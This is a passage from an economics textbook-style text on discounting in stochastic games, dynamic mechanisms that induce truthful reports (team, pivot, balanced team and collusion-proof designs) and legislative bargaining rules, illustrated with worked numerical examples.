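The loan also shows why Shapley's theorem needs a common factor. In each period, one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, but with $R = 1.5$ the totals are 0.35 and 0.25, which add up to 0.60. In general, if player 1 receives $x_t$ in period $t$ and player 2 receives $-x_t$, the totals add up to

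$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(\delta_1^{\,t-1} - \delta_2^{\,t-1}\right)x_t,$$

which is zero for every possible stream only if $\delta_1 = \delta_2$. With different factors, a finite game of this kind still has a stationary equilibrium by the theorem of Fink and Takahashi, but it need not have a single value that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to.

*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (1999) shows that as both players become extremely patient, equilibrium payoffs approach the zero-sum result in some cases, depending on the players' relative patience. Other games still have cooperative equilibria whose payoffs do not approach it. Using several discount factors does not prevent the zero-sum result if both players apply them in the same way. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, Filar and Vrieze studied finite zero-sum games where both players evaluate payoffs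 by the same combination of two discounted sums. These games have a value, and both players have optimal Markov strategies.

### Comparing people

A common discount factor lets us compare payoffs at different dates, but it does not determine how much a unit of payoff for one player should count against a unit for another. Like the test for payoff-relevant histories, player 1's best plan does not change if we multiply all of player 1's payoffs by ten, so all equilibria stay the same. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves a converse for one-period games. Among transformations that act on each player's payoffs separately for each strategy, the only ones that always preserve the set of equilibria multiply the player's payoffs by a positive number and add a term that may depend on the other players' strategies but not on the player's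 own.

Rescaling one player's payoffs can, however, change the efficient plan. If the planner in our example weights the players equally and both players have the same δ, the planner always gives 2 to player 2 instead of 1 to player 1. If we multiply player 1's payoffs by ten, the planner always gives 10 to player 1 instead of 2 to player 2. We could not tell from equilibrium behaviour which scale is right.

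A theorem by Harsanyi, which Pitis uses, doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't determine how much weight each individual's utility gets. Under the theorem, if individuals and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

When players have different discount factors, "equal weights" is ambiguous. Jackson and Yariv point out that converting discounted totals into per-period averages changes the relative weight of patient and impatient people in the sum. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the conversion multiplies player 1's total by 0.1 and player 2's by 0.5. A planner who weights the averages equally therefore pays player 2 for four periods before switching, compared with two periods when the totals are weighted equally. With a common factor, the conversion multiplies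 everyone's total by the same number and doesn't change the plan.

We therefore need either explicit weights or a common scale, such as money, to call one plan better for the group when some players lose from it. If each player values money in proportion to its amount, adding up payoffs gives the total surplus in money. A designer of a mechanism with payments often wants to maximise this surplus, but adding payoffs this way does not imply that an extra dollar does everyone equal good. We need neither weights nor a common scale when one plan is better for every player. In the resource game with δ = 0.9, for example, both players are better off under mutual conservation than under mutual extraction.

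### When is a common factor reasonable?

The case for a common discount factor is strongest if discounting reflects only the risk that the game ends, and the same event ends it for everyone. All players then have the same δ, the probability that the game continues. If they are also impatient to different degrees, each player's factor is that probability multiplied by a personal factor, and the players' discounted payoffs no longer combine into one discounted sum.

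A common interest rate can also justify a common δ when payoffs are money. If everyone can borrow and lend freely at the same rate, people with different tastes will still rank streams of money by their present value at that rate, because they can rearrange the timing of their spending. This argument fails if one firm pays more for credit than another or cannot borrow at all. It also does not apply to payoffs that people cannot trade, such as health.

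The assumption of a common discount factor is doubtful for households and for climate policy. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than her husband, so the spouses have different reasons to save. On climate policy, Neyman points out that countries' discount rates differ, are rarely known precisely and may themselves summarise disagreements between agencies or generations.

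In practice, small differences between discount factors may not matter, but how small they must be depends on how patient the players are. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89 in the planner's example, the planner does best by paying player 2 for 63 periods and then switching to player 1, but the switch adds only about 0.001 to a total of 18.2. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the switch comes after 69 periods and raises the total from 100 to about 125. The interest rates that the factors imply are a better guide than the difference between the factors, which is 0.01 in both cases. The rates are 11.1% and 12.4% per period in the first case, but 1.0% and 2.0% in the second, where the less patient player requires twice as much interest as the other.

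## How does one show that a dynamic mechanism induces honest reports?

The planner in the previous section knew everyone's payoffs. Often, though, only a firm knows its own costs, and only a bidder knows what a licence is worth to it, so the planner has to ask them, and they may lie. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into decisions and payments. To show that a mechanism induces honest reports, we usually choose payments that give each participant the planner's objective, check that no participant gains from a single lie, and then use the one-shot deviation principle to rule out longer plans of lies.

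### Reports, decisions and payments

We call the participants *agents*. Agent $i$'s private information in period $t$ is a *type* $\theta_{i,t}$, such as the agent's current value for an item. In each period:

1. every agent privately learns their current type;
2. all agents simultaneously report a type, $r_{i,t}$, which may be false;
3. the planner makes a decision $x_t$ and pays each agent $y_{i,t}$, which is negative if the agent has to pay.

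Agent $i$'s payoff in period $t$ is $v_i(x_t, \theta_{i,t}) + y_{i,t}$, the agent's value for the decision $x_t$ plus a monetary transfer. Each agent's type follows a Markov process, with the next type drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the current type and the decision. We assume for now that values are bounded, that an agent's value does not depend on other agents' types, and that types are independent across agents given the decisions. All agents have the same discount factor δ.

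Since the payoffs add up over time, the planner's best achievable total value satisfies

$$W(\theta) = \max_x \left[\sum_i v_i(x, \theta_i) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\left[W(\theta') \mid x, \theta\right]\right],$$

where $\theta$ lists all current types and $\theta'$ lists the next ones. We write $x^*(\theta)$ for an efficient decision, one that attains the maximum.

*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) proves a dynamic version of the *revelation principle*: if any mechanism produces a given outcome in equilibrium, so does one that asks agents for all their private information and in which they report it truthfully. The same mechanism may also have other equilibria with different outcomes.

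### Equilibrium when part of the state is private

In the stochastic games discussed so far, all players see the state. Here the natural state is the list of all agents' current types, and each agent sees only their own. Subgame perfection then adds few restrictions, because a subgame cannot begin at a point where some agent doesn't know what has happened. The usual replacement is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which requires each agent's strategy to be a best response, given the agent's beliefs, wherever that agent has to choose. For example, in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016), agents believe that the others' latest reports were truthful.

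*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) uses a stronger condition, *periodic ex post incentive compatibility*. Truthful reporting must be a best response after every history and for all current types of the other agents, provided the others report truthfully. An agent who learned everyone's current type just before reporting would therefore still have no reason to lie. The condition is called "periodic" because the agent may learn something in a later period and then regret the report.

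Suppose that payments depend only on current reports and that everyone could see all current types. The mechanism would then be an ordinary stochastic game whose state is the list of types, and "report your own type" would be a stationary strategy. Periodic ex post incentive compatibility makes this strategy a best response in every state, so truth-telling is a Markov perfect equilibrium of this game. A truthful perfect Bayesian equilibrium need not have this property, because truth may be optimal only on average over the types that an agent cannot see. If payments also depend on earlier reports, the state must include those reports.

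### The team mechanism

The *team mechanism* pays each agent the total value that the other agents get from the current decision, according to their own reports:

$$y_{i,t} = \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(x_t, r_{j,t}).$$

Cavallo, Parkes and Singh proposed payments of this kind for dynamic problems in 2006, as Bergemann and Välimäki note. Susan Athey and Ilya Segal studied them in a more general model, published in 2013.

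Suppose that everyone except agent $i$ always reports truthfully.

1. *The agent's payoff is the total surplus.* Agent $i$ gets their own value plus the others' true values, so in every period the agent's payoff equals $\sum_j v_j(x_t, \theta_{j,t})$. The agent therefore wants to maximise the same sum as the planner.
2. *Truth achieves the maximum.* If agent $i$ is truthful too, every decision is efficient, and the agent's continuation value is $W(\theta)$.
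3. *One lie cannot help.* Suppose agent $i$ reports $r$ once and then returns to the truth. The planner chooses $x' = x^*(r, \theta_{-i})$, and the agent gets
$$\sum_j v_j(x', \theta_j) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\left[W(\theta') \mid x', \theta\right] \;\le\; W(\theta).$$
The inequality holds because $x'$ is one of the decisions that the planner could have chosen at the true types.
4. *No plan of lies can help.* Values are bounded and δ is below 1, so continuity at infinity holds. By the one-shot deviation principle, no longer plan improves on the truth either.

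Step 3 holds for every possible list of the others' types, so agent $i$'s beliefs about them don't matter. It also holds whether or not agent $i$ has lied before. Truth-telling is therefore periodic ex post incentive compatible.

For this mechanism, we can also show without the one-shot principle that honesty is optimal. Any plan of lies leads to some stream of decisions, and the agent's payoff is the total surplus from that stream, which cannot exceed the planner's maximum. We need the one-shot principle for mechanisms in which an agent's payoff differs from the total surplus.

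The proof requires the other agents to be truthful. In a one-period version, truth is best whatever the others report, but in a dynamic mechanism the others can react to today's report, for instance by planning to lie tomorrow unless you lie today.

It also requires that other people's values do not depend on agent $i$'s type. Suppose one bidder has private information about how much oil lies under a field, which affects the field's value to everyone. The planner would use this bidder's report to calculate the others' values, so the bidder could raise their own payment by exaggerating. He and Li avoid this by paying each agent the others' *realised* payoffs from the previous period, divided by δ to make up for the delay. A lie then affects the payment only through the decision, so the proof above still holds. The method works only if agents can observe their own realised payoffs before the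 next payment, which is easier to assume in a long relationship than in a single auction.

### A two-period example

A planner has one item to lend out in each of two periods. Agent 1 values it at 4 per period. Agent 2 values it at 3, but will value it at 6 in the second period after using it in the first. Only agent 2 knows about this rise and could falsely report that there will be none. With δ = 0.9, the possible plans are worth:

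| Who gets the item | Value in period 1 | Value in period 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 twice | 3 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Agent 1 twice | 4 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 4 | 3 | 6.7 |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | 3 | 4 | 6.6 |

If agent 2 tells the truth, the planner gives agent 2 the item twice, and agent 2's team payoff is 8.4. If agent 2 denies the rise, the planner gives the item to agent 1 twice and pays agent 2 the resulting value of 4 each time, which is worth 7.6. The lie therefore lowers agent 2's payoff and the total surplus by the same amount, 0.8.

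Suppose that agent 2's own discount factor is 0.2, while the planner still uses 0.9 for everybody. Telling the truth is then worth $3 + 0.2 \times 6 = 4.2$ to agent 2 and lying is worth $4 + 0.2 \times 4 = 4.8$, so agent 2 lies. Agent 2 prefers the truth only if $3 + 6\delta_2 \ge 4 + 4\delta_2$, or $\delta_2 \ge 0.5$. The one-shot principle still applies to agent 2, whose discounting is consistent, but the proof fails in its first step because agent 2 no longer maximises the planner's sum.

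A planner who knew both discount factors could fix this by discounting each agent's values at that agent's factor and rescaling the payments. A second-period payment would have to be $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ times as large for agent 2 to give it the same weight as in the planner's sum. With a common factor, no adjustment is needed.

The team mechanism is expensive. When agent 2 is truthful, the planner pays agent 1 the values 3 and 6, worth 8.4 in total, which is the entire surplus. With $n$ agents, the payments add up to $n - 1$ times the surplus.

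### The pivot mechanism

The planner can recover money without changing incentives by charging each agent an amount that the agent cannot influence. A natural choice is the surplus that the others could achieve without the agent. Let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be that surplus. What agent $i$ keeps is their *marginal contribution*,

$$M_i(\theta) = W(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta).$$

Bergemann and Välimäki's *dynamic pivot mechanism* spreads this amount over time. They define a *flow* marginal contribution $m_i$, the part that belongs to the current period, by

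$$M_i(\theta) = m_i(\theta) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\left[M_i(\theta') \mid x^*, \theta\right],$$

and choose the agent's payment $p_i$ so that the agent's payoff in each period is $m_i$. Hence $p_i = v_i - m_i$. If $x_{-i}$ is the decision the planner would make without agent $i$, substituting the definitions gives

$$p_i(\theta) = \sum_{j \ne i}\left[v_j(x_{-i}, \theta_j) - v_j(x^*, \theta_j)\right] + \delta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[W_{-i}(\theta') \mid x_{-i}, \theta\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[W_{-i}(\theta') \mid x^*, \theta\right]\right).$$

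The sum is the value the others lose today because of agent $i$, and the last term is the value they lose from tomorrow on.

To check a single lie, suppose that agent $i$'s report leads to $x'$ instead of $x^*$ and that the agent is truthful afterwards. The agent's payoff is today's value, minus the payment, plus the discounted marginal contribution from tomorrow on. The terms for $W_{-i}$ after $x'$ cancel, which leaves

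$$\sum_j v_j(x', \theta_j) + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\left[W(\theta') \mid x', \theta\right] - W_{-i}(\theta).$$

This is the agent's payoff from the same lie in the team mechanism minus an amount that does not depend on the report. By the inequality in step 3, truth is again the best report.

In the two-period example, agent 2 pays 4 in each period because agent 1 would otherwise have the item. Under truthful reporting, agent 2 loses 1 in the first period and gains 2 in the second, which is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$. Denying the rise yields 0. If agent 2's personal discount factor is 0.2, reporting truthfully is worth −0.6, so agent 2 gains 0.6 by lying, as in the team mechanism.

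The future term in the payment can make prices much lower than in a one-off auction. Suppose three people need a machine for one period each, and their tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4. Whoever goes first only delays the other two by one period. At δ = 0.9, the others' tasks are worth $6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 9.6$ without the delay and 8.64 with it, so the first user pays 0.96. In an auction for a single use of the machine, the price would be 6.

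Bergemann and Välimäki also consider a licence that the planner assigns anew each period, where only the current holder learns more about its worth. The holder $i$ pays a price of $(1-\delta)W_{-i}$. With two bidders, this is the rival's current expected value, but with three or more it exceeds the highest expected value among the rivals, because without the holder the planner could try one rival and switch to another if the results were disappointing. The price stays the same while the same bidder holds the licence, even if that bidder's estimate changes.

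Agents always want to stay in this mechanism because their continuation value is their marginal contribution, which is at least what they would get by leaving. The planner needs to commit only to the current period's payments, because with a common δ the efficient plan remains efficient as time passes. Other payment schedules with the same present value, such as one that postpones part of each payment, would give the same incentive to report truthfully. Bergemann and Välimäki single out the pivot payments by requiring that an agent who can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives anything. If the range of possible types is wide enough, no other efficient mechanism satisfies both this requirement and the incentive and participation conditions. For instance, if payments came later, an agent who wanted only today's decision could leave before paying in full.

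Payments in the pivot mechanism are never negative if all decisions remain available to the others when an agent leaves. This condition fails when a seller leaves and takes the item along. If a seller has a cost of 1 and a buyer a value of 3, neither can gain anything without the other, so each has a marginal contribution of 2 and receives that amount as a payoff. Their payoffs add up to 4, but trade creates a surplus of only 2, so someone else has to supply the other 2.

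Yoon (2015), in *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism*, covers such deficits with a lump-sum fee at the start. This works if the agents are patient enough and their types follow a finite, irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain that decisions do not affect. An agent whose current type has little to gain from the mechanism is still willing to pay the fee because he expects better types later. The fee can fail if some agents know that they will never value anything the planner could offer, since they would refuse to pay.

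### Balancing the budget

Yoon's fees cover the deficit on average over the whole course of the mechanism. Athey and Segal's *balanced team mechanism* makes the payments among agents sum to zero in every period.

Let $U_{-i}(\theta)$ be the others' expected discounted value from the current period on, if everyone is truthful and decisions are efficient. When agent $i$ reports, the planner calculates how much the report changes the forecast of this value:

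$$\gamma_{i,t} = \mathbb{E}\left[U_{-i}(r_{i,t}, \theta_{-i,t}) \mid r_{t-1}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[U_{-i}(\theta_t) \mid r_{t-1}\right].$$

Both forecasts start from last period's reports and decision. The first takes agent $i$'s new report as given and averages over the others' new types, while the second averages over agent $i$'s new type too. Agent $i$ receives $\gamma_{i,t}$, and the other $n-1$ agents share the cost equally. After contributing to everyone else's payments, agent $i$ is left with

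$$y_{i,t} = \gamma_{i,t} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\gamma_{j,t}.$$

The contributions do not affect agent $i$'s incentives. If agent $j$ is truthful, the expected value of $\gamma_{j,t}$ given agent $i$'s information is zero whatever agent $i$ has reported, because the expected value of an updated forecast equals the old forecast.

We still have to show that $\gamma_i$ gives agent $i$ the right incentives. Suppose the agent lies today, which leads to decision $x'$, and tells the truth from tomorrow on. Today's payment includes the others' value from $x'$ and a forecast of their future value based on the false report. Tomorrow's payment subtracts this forecast and replaces it with one based on the agent's true new type. Once we discount tomorrow's payment, the false forecast cancels, and the agent is left with the others' true expected value under $x'$, minus an amount that today's report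 cannot change. The agent therefore faces the planner's problem, which a truthful report solves, so a single lie is not profitable. By the one-shot principle, no other deviation is profitable either.

In the two-period example, suppose everyone initially assigns probability 1/2 to agent 2's value rising after use. If agent 2 reports a rise, agent 1 never gets the item; otherwise agent 1 gets it twice, which is worth 7.6. The initial forecast of agent 1's value is therefore 3.8. Agent 2 pays 3.8 after reporting a rise and receives 3.8 after reporting none.

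| Agent 2's true situation | First report | Agent 2's total payoff | Agent 1's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value will rise | Rise | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Value will rise | No rise | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Value will not rise | No rise | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Value will not rise | Rise | 2.8 | 3.8 |

In the last row, agent 2 gets the item, worth 3, in period 1 and pays 3.8. In period 2 agent 2 truthfully reports a value of 3, so the item goes to agent 1, and agent 2 receives 4 for this unexpected improvement. Agent 2's total payoff is $3 - 3.8 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2.8$. Each lie lowers agent 2's payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the surplus, 0.8 in one case and 1 in the other.

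Unlike the team and pivot mechanisms, this one relies on agents not knowing each other's new types when they report. An agent who did know them could foresee how the others' reports would change the payments. Truth-telling is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but not necessarily a periodic ex post one.

### Why must a liar want to be truthful again?

A seller maximising revenue may prefer an inefficient decision rule, and an agent's payoff then no longer coincides with the total surplus. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) characterise all the decision rules for which some payments induce honest reports, when each agent's type in each period is a number from a continuous range.

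Proofs use the fact that, in a Markov environment, an agent's past true types do not affect her values or future types once her current type is given. Suppose Ann falsely reported $r$ yesterday, while Bob reported $r$ truthfully. If they have the same type today and have made the same reports, they have the same options and prospects, so if truth is best for Bob, it is also best for Ann. Therefore, if truth is optimal for agents who have always been truthful, it is also optimal after any lie.

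The one-shot test needs this property because it values a lie on the assumption that the agent is truthful afterwards. If an agent who has lied would rather keep lying, the first lie can be worth more than the value used in the test. Pavan and colleagues' *Supplement to “Dynamic Mechanism Design”* (2014) gives a two-period example in which the property fails. A buyer's value for an item is the product of two types, one from each period. Suppose each type is 0.4 or 0.8, and the buyer gets the item, at a price of 0.5, only after reporting 0.8 twice. A buyer who has always been truthful is willing to remain so, since the item is worth 0.64 if both types are 0.8. But suppose the buyer's first type was 0.4, the buyer falsely reported 0.8, and the second type is 0.8. Reporting the second type truthfully would mean paying 0.5 for an item worth 0.32, so the buyer lies again.

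The environment is not Markov, because the first type still affects the value in the second period. No mechanism that asks only for the current type can implement this rule and make honest reporting optimal after every history. The planner could instead ask for the whole list of types every period, as Myerson and Townsend suggested in the 1980s. The buyer's type is then that list, so the environment becomes Markov, and a buyer who has lied can correct earlier reports.

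In Markov environments, Pavan and colleagues reduce truthfulness to a condition on single lies. Fix an agent's past reports, and suppose the agent's current type is $\theta$. Let $D(q)$ be the rate at which the payoff from truth-telling rises with the current type at $q$. Let $D^r(q)$ be the same rate for an agent who reports $r$ today regardless of the true type and is truthful afterwards. The two payoffs are equal when the true type is $r$, so the loss from reporting $r$ instead of $\theta$ is the integral of the difference between the two rates. A rule can be made truthful if and only if this loss is never negative:

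$$\int_r^{\theta}\left[D(q) - D^r(q)\right]dq \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ and } r.$$

This *integral monotonicity* condition must hold for every agent after every truthful history. The rates depend only on the decision rule and the type process, so we can check the condition before working out any payments. In a one-period sale where a buyer of type $q$ values a quantity $x$ at $qx$, the rate $D(q)$ is the quantity that type receives, and the condition holds if higher types get more.

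With several periods, today's type also affects later types. Suppose raising today's type by one unit raises the type $k$ periods later by $\varphi^k$, with $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. The quantity $k$ periods from now then has weight $(\delta\varphi)^k$. For honest reporting, it is enough that a higher report raises the expected weighted sum of quantities, even if it lowers the quantity in some periods.

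A second difficulty arises when types have no upper limit, because the payments that support truth-telling may then be unbounded and the usual argument from continuity at infinity isn't available. Pavan and colleagues prove a one-shot principle for this case from two weaker bounds. The first puts an upper bound on what an agent can receive in the distant future, so late payments to a liar are small or negative. The second limits the size of payments to a truthful agent in proportion to the agent's type, so an agent who returns to the truth at a late date loses little by doing so. Any profitable infinite plan of lies would therefore remain profitable if the agent stopped lying at some finite date, and the usual backward argument then applies. The first bound follows from the one-shot test, because if some report brought in enormous payments, another type would gain by making that report once.

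### Mechanisms without an enforcer

So far the planner could enforce decisions and payments. Firms in a cartel or countries in a treaty often have nobody to do this, so each agent must be willing to carry out the plan. Athey and Segal showed that patient agents can sustain the balanced team mechanism by themselves if their types follow a suitable finite Markov chain. Escobar and Toikka (2013) state in *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* that the result also requires an equilibrium of the one-period game that the agents can use as a punishment. When types keep changing, an agent's current type has little effect on its long-run payoff, so a patient agent with an unfavourable type today still has a reason to continue with the plan.

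Escobar and Toikka use no payments. In their main example, two firms sell to one buyer per period. Firm 1's cost is low or high, and firm 2's is medium or very high, so firm 2 is cheaper only when its cost is medium and firm 1's is high. Each firm's cost stays the same from one period to the next with probability $p$. The firms would like the cheaper one to serve the buyer at the monopoly price, which is efficient for them but not for the buyer. But each firm is tempted to understate its cost to win the sale.

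If costs are independent over time, a budget of reports solves the problem. Each firm must report each of its two cost levels in half of the periods, so a firm that understates its cost now has to forgo sales later. This scheme is vulnerable if costs are persistent, because a high cost reported by firm 1 in one period makes another likely in the next. Firm 2 can then report a medium cost exactly in the periods that follow a high report by firm 1. It keeps to its budget but makes a sale in a fraction $p/2$ of the periods, instead of 1/4 with honest reports. If the monopoly price is 10, firm 2's costs are 2 and 4, and $p = 0.9$, its average profit rises from 2 to 3.15.

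Escobar and Toikka's mechanism therefore tests whether a firm's reports have the right frequencies for each combination of previous reports and the rival's current report. If a firm fails, the mechanism replaces all its later reports with random ones that imitate its cost process. A truthful firm almost always passes, and it faces the same pattern of rival reports as it would if the rival were truthful. Each firm can therefore secure nearly its share of the efficient profits by telling the truth. Because these shares add up to the total efficient profits, no firm can get much more than its share in any equilibrium.

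This argument determines the payoffs without showing that anyone reports truthfully. To remove the enforcer, Escobar and Toikka punish a firm that charges the wrong price with a price war and then reward the rival for fighting it. For almost all payoffs in their class of games, sufficiently patient players can come close to any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than a certain punishment level. The result requires that the players' types be independent of each other and that every type can eventually change into every other. If types never change, even very patient players cannot come close to efficiency in some games. The strategies depend on long records of past reports, so the equilibria are not Markov in the current types.

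### Is the balanced mechanism robust?

In *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Csóka (2021) accepts that truth-telling is an equilibrium of the balanced team mechanism but argues that we should not expect agents to play it. In his example, Blue and Red each gain 4 from a project if their final type is high and 1 if it is low, while Green loses 6, so the project is efficient only if both types are high. There is no discounting, and in each round before the decision, Blue and Red report the probability that their final type will be high.

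If the project goes ahead, the agents other than Blue gain $4 - 6 = -2$ in total. Blue's payment in round $t$ is therefore

$$\gamma_t^{\text{Blue}} = 2\, r_{t-1}^{\text{Red}}\left(r_{t-1}^{\text{Blue}} - r_t^{\text{Blue}}\right).$$

In effect, Blue can buy and sell probability at a price set by Red's *previous* report, and Red can do the same at a price set by Blue's. Suppose both start at 1/2 and there are two rounds. If both report 0 in the first round, each sells half a unit at a price of 1 and earns 0.5. The price then falls to zero, so both can report 1 in the second round for free, and the project goes ahead whatever their types. With many other agents to share the cost, Blue and Red each expect nearly 3 instead of the 1 they would get from honest reports. The total surplus falls from 0.5 to −1. With more rounds, they can repeat the cycle at the others' expense.

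Blue and Red do not have to arrange this in advance. Once Red has reported 0, raising the reported probability cannot lower Blue's payoff, and it will increase it if Red's report was false. Honest reporting is therefore weakly dominated by the strategy of answering a report of 0 with a report of 1 and otherwise reporting honestly. Honest reporting remains an equilibrium because an agent who fully trusts the other's report expects no gain from responding this way. Csóka argues that if one agent might have even slightly different information about the other than the latest report conveys, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium involves alternating high and low reports. He also objects that the mechanism requires everyone, including the planner, to know the agents' initial types.

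The criticism is consistent with Athey and Segal's theorem, whose assumptions exclude such differences in information. But it shows that the theorem depends heavily on those assumptions. If an equilibrium disappears when agents have slightly more information than the model allows, it is a weak basis for predicting behaviour.

In Csóka's alternative, the planner processes the reports one at a time and evaluates each report using those already received in the same round. Each agent pays for exactly the change in their own expected value, rather than an equal share of the cost. If Blue's report raises Red's expected value by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays Blue 15 and Blue pays Green 5.

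An honest agent's expected payoff, including payments, then stays constant on average. Payments offset the effect of other agents' reports on the agent's expected value, and the agent's own truthful reports change that value by zero on average. Honesty thus guarantees agent $i$ a fixed expected payoff $C_i$, whatever the others do. These guarantees add up to the largest possible total surplus. If the others are honest, they receive their guarantees, so at most $C_i$ remains for agent $i$, and lying cannot raise agent $i$'s expected payoff. The same argument applies to any group of agents who lie together.

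In Csóka's example, averaging over the order of the reports makes the price depend equally on the other agent's old and new reports. Blue and Red then buy and sell at the same price, so they gain nothing from the cycle. With two agents who never receive news in the same round, the new mechanism coincides with Athey and Segal's. This is why agent 1 in the two-period example gets 3.8 whatever agent 2 reports.

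The guarantee still requires that each agent be able to keep news about their own type secret until they report it. If others could learn the news first, they could change their reports before the agent received the payment for it.

In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues show that all Nash equilibria of the guaranteed-payoff mechanism give the agents the same payoffs. By contrast, eliminating weakly dominated strategies may leave both the balanced team mechanism and the pivot mechanism with only inefficient equilibria. The original team mechanism is also vulnerable to collusion. In the two-period example, if agent 1 claims to value the item at 100, its payoff falls from 8.4 to 7.6 but agent 2's rises from 8.4 to 190, so the two could easily agree on a side payment.

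Later research addresses the remaining weakness, the need to know the initial types. Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, constructs mechanisms that do not use prior beliefs about types. One of them, for repeatedly allocating a single good, guarantees about 87% of the maximum utility. Honesty is a fallback that secures each agent a minimum payoff, and Csóka does not predict that agents will be honest. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) applies the same reasoning where the guarantees do not add up to the full surplus. No agent's equilibrium payoff can fall below what the agent can secure alone, so even partial guarantees limit how inefficient an equilibrium can be.

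Other recent papers apply or refine these ideas. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) studies contracts for projects with uncertain progress, and *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (2026) models groups of agents who coordinate their reports. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the planner knows how types and values evolve. A planner who must learn this while running the pivot mechanism can only approximate the efficient decisions and payments, so an agent may gain a little by lying. The earlier bound on how one-shot errors add up also limits the gain from lying over several periods.

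## How are bargaining and voting rules compared?

Legislatures, company boards and treaty conferences often decide by bargaining and voting, without asking anyone to report private information. To compare two bargaining or voting rules, we solve for the continuation values under each, confirm that the strategies are an equilibrium by checking that no player gains from a one-shot deviation, and compare who gets what and how soon.

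### Majority rule and unanimity

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature whose members each want benefits for their own district. In each round, one member is chosen at random to propose a division of a surplus of 1. Under a *closed rule*, the members vote on the proposal immediately. The game ends if the proposal passes. Otherwise a new round begins, and all members discount payoffs by the same factor δ for each round of delay. The state consists of the current proposer and the current proposal. Rejected proposals affect neither payoffs nor feasible actions, so they are not part of the state.

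Suppose there are three members with equal chances to propose, and δ = 0.9. We look for a stationary equilibrium that treats the members alike and leads to immediate agreement. Before the proposer is chosen, the members' expected payoffs add up to 1, so each expects 1/3. If a proposal fails, each member's discounted expected payoff is $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$, so a member accepts any offer of at least 0.3. Under majority rule, the proposer needs one other vote, so she gives 0.3 to a randomly chosen member and keeps 0.7. Under unanimity, she gives 0.3 to each of the other two and keeps 0.4.

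These strategies pass the one-shot test. A proposer who offers a partner less than 0.3 is turned down and expects 0.3 instead of 0.7 or 0.4, and a proposer who offers more than 0.3 keeps less without gaining anything. A partner who rejects 0.3 gets 0.3 on average, so rejecting is no better than accepting.

Under majority rule with simultaneous voting, the test alone does not rule out a stranger equilibrium in which everybody accepts every proposal. No single vote can then defeat a proposal, so nobody gains by rejecting one, and the proposer keeps the whole surplus. Baron and Ferejohn avoid this by having members vote openly, one after another. If the first responder rejects a proposal, the second decides the outcome and will reject any share below 0.3.

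Each member expects 1/3 under both rules, so a risk-neutral member who doesn't yet know who will propose has no reason to prefer either. The rules differ in how unequal the result is. With $n$ members and $q$ votes required, the proposer keeps

$$1 - (q-1)\frac{\delta}{n}.$$

With 101 members and δ = 0.9, the proposer's share is 0.55 under majority rule and 0.11 under unanimity. The majority proposer's share is smaller than the 0.7 in the three-member game, but each partner gets only 0.009. In this sense, the proposer's advantage grows with the size of the legislature, as Squintani puts it in *Models of Elections*.

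### Who may propose, and who may amend?

Procedures can differ in how they choose the proposer as well as in their voting rule. Kim (2019), in *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, has the proposer chosen at random, but a member whose proposal fails cannot propose again until everyone else has had a turn. The state then includes the number of members still waiting for a turn, and we solve backward through a cycle of three rounds.

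1. In the third round, only one member may propose. A rejection would start a new cycle, worth 0.3 to each member today, so the proposer pays 0.3 to one of the others and keeps 0.7. The two earlier proposers have equal chances of being the partner, so each expects 0.15.
2. In the second round, the first proposer is the cheapest partner, because waiting is worth only $0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.135$ to that member. The second proposer pays 0.135 and keeps 0.865. Before chance picks between the two members who may propose, each of them expects half of that, 0.4325.
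3. In the first round, a partner therefore costs $0.9 \times 0.4325 = 0.389$, and the proposer keeps 0.611.

The proposer gets less than the 0.7 in Baron and Ferejohn's game because a proposer whose offer fails now loses the next two turns, which raises the share needed to win the other members' votes. Kim shows that the difference remains even if members are perfectly patient.

Under an *open rule*, other members may amend a proposal before the vote. *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (Britz and Gersbach, 2026) studies a simplified game in which, after each proposal, a randomly chosen other member either endorses it, which leads to an immediate majority vote, or replaces it with an amendment, which takes a round. The member who made the amendment is then in the same position as the original proposer.

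Let $V$ be a proposer's expected payoff before chance picks the possible amender, and let $U$ be the average expected payoff of the other two. A member can get $0.9V$ by amending, so an endorsement costs at least that much. Suppose the proposer offers $0.9V$ to one member and nothing to the other. Half the time the favoured member comes up and endorses. Otherwise the excluded member comes up, amends the proposal, and picks a partner at random. The total expected surplus is then

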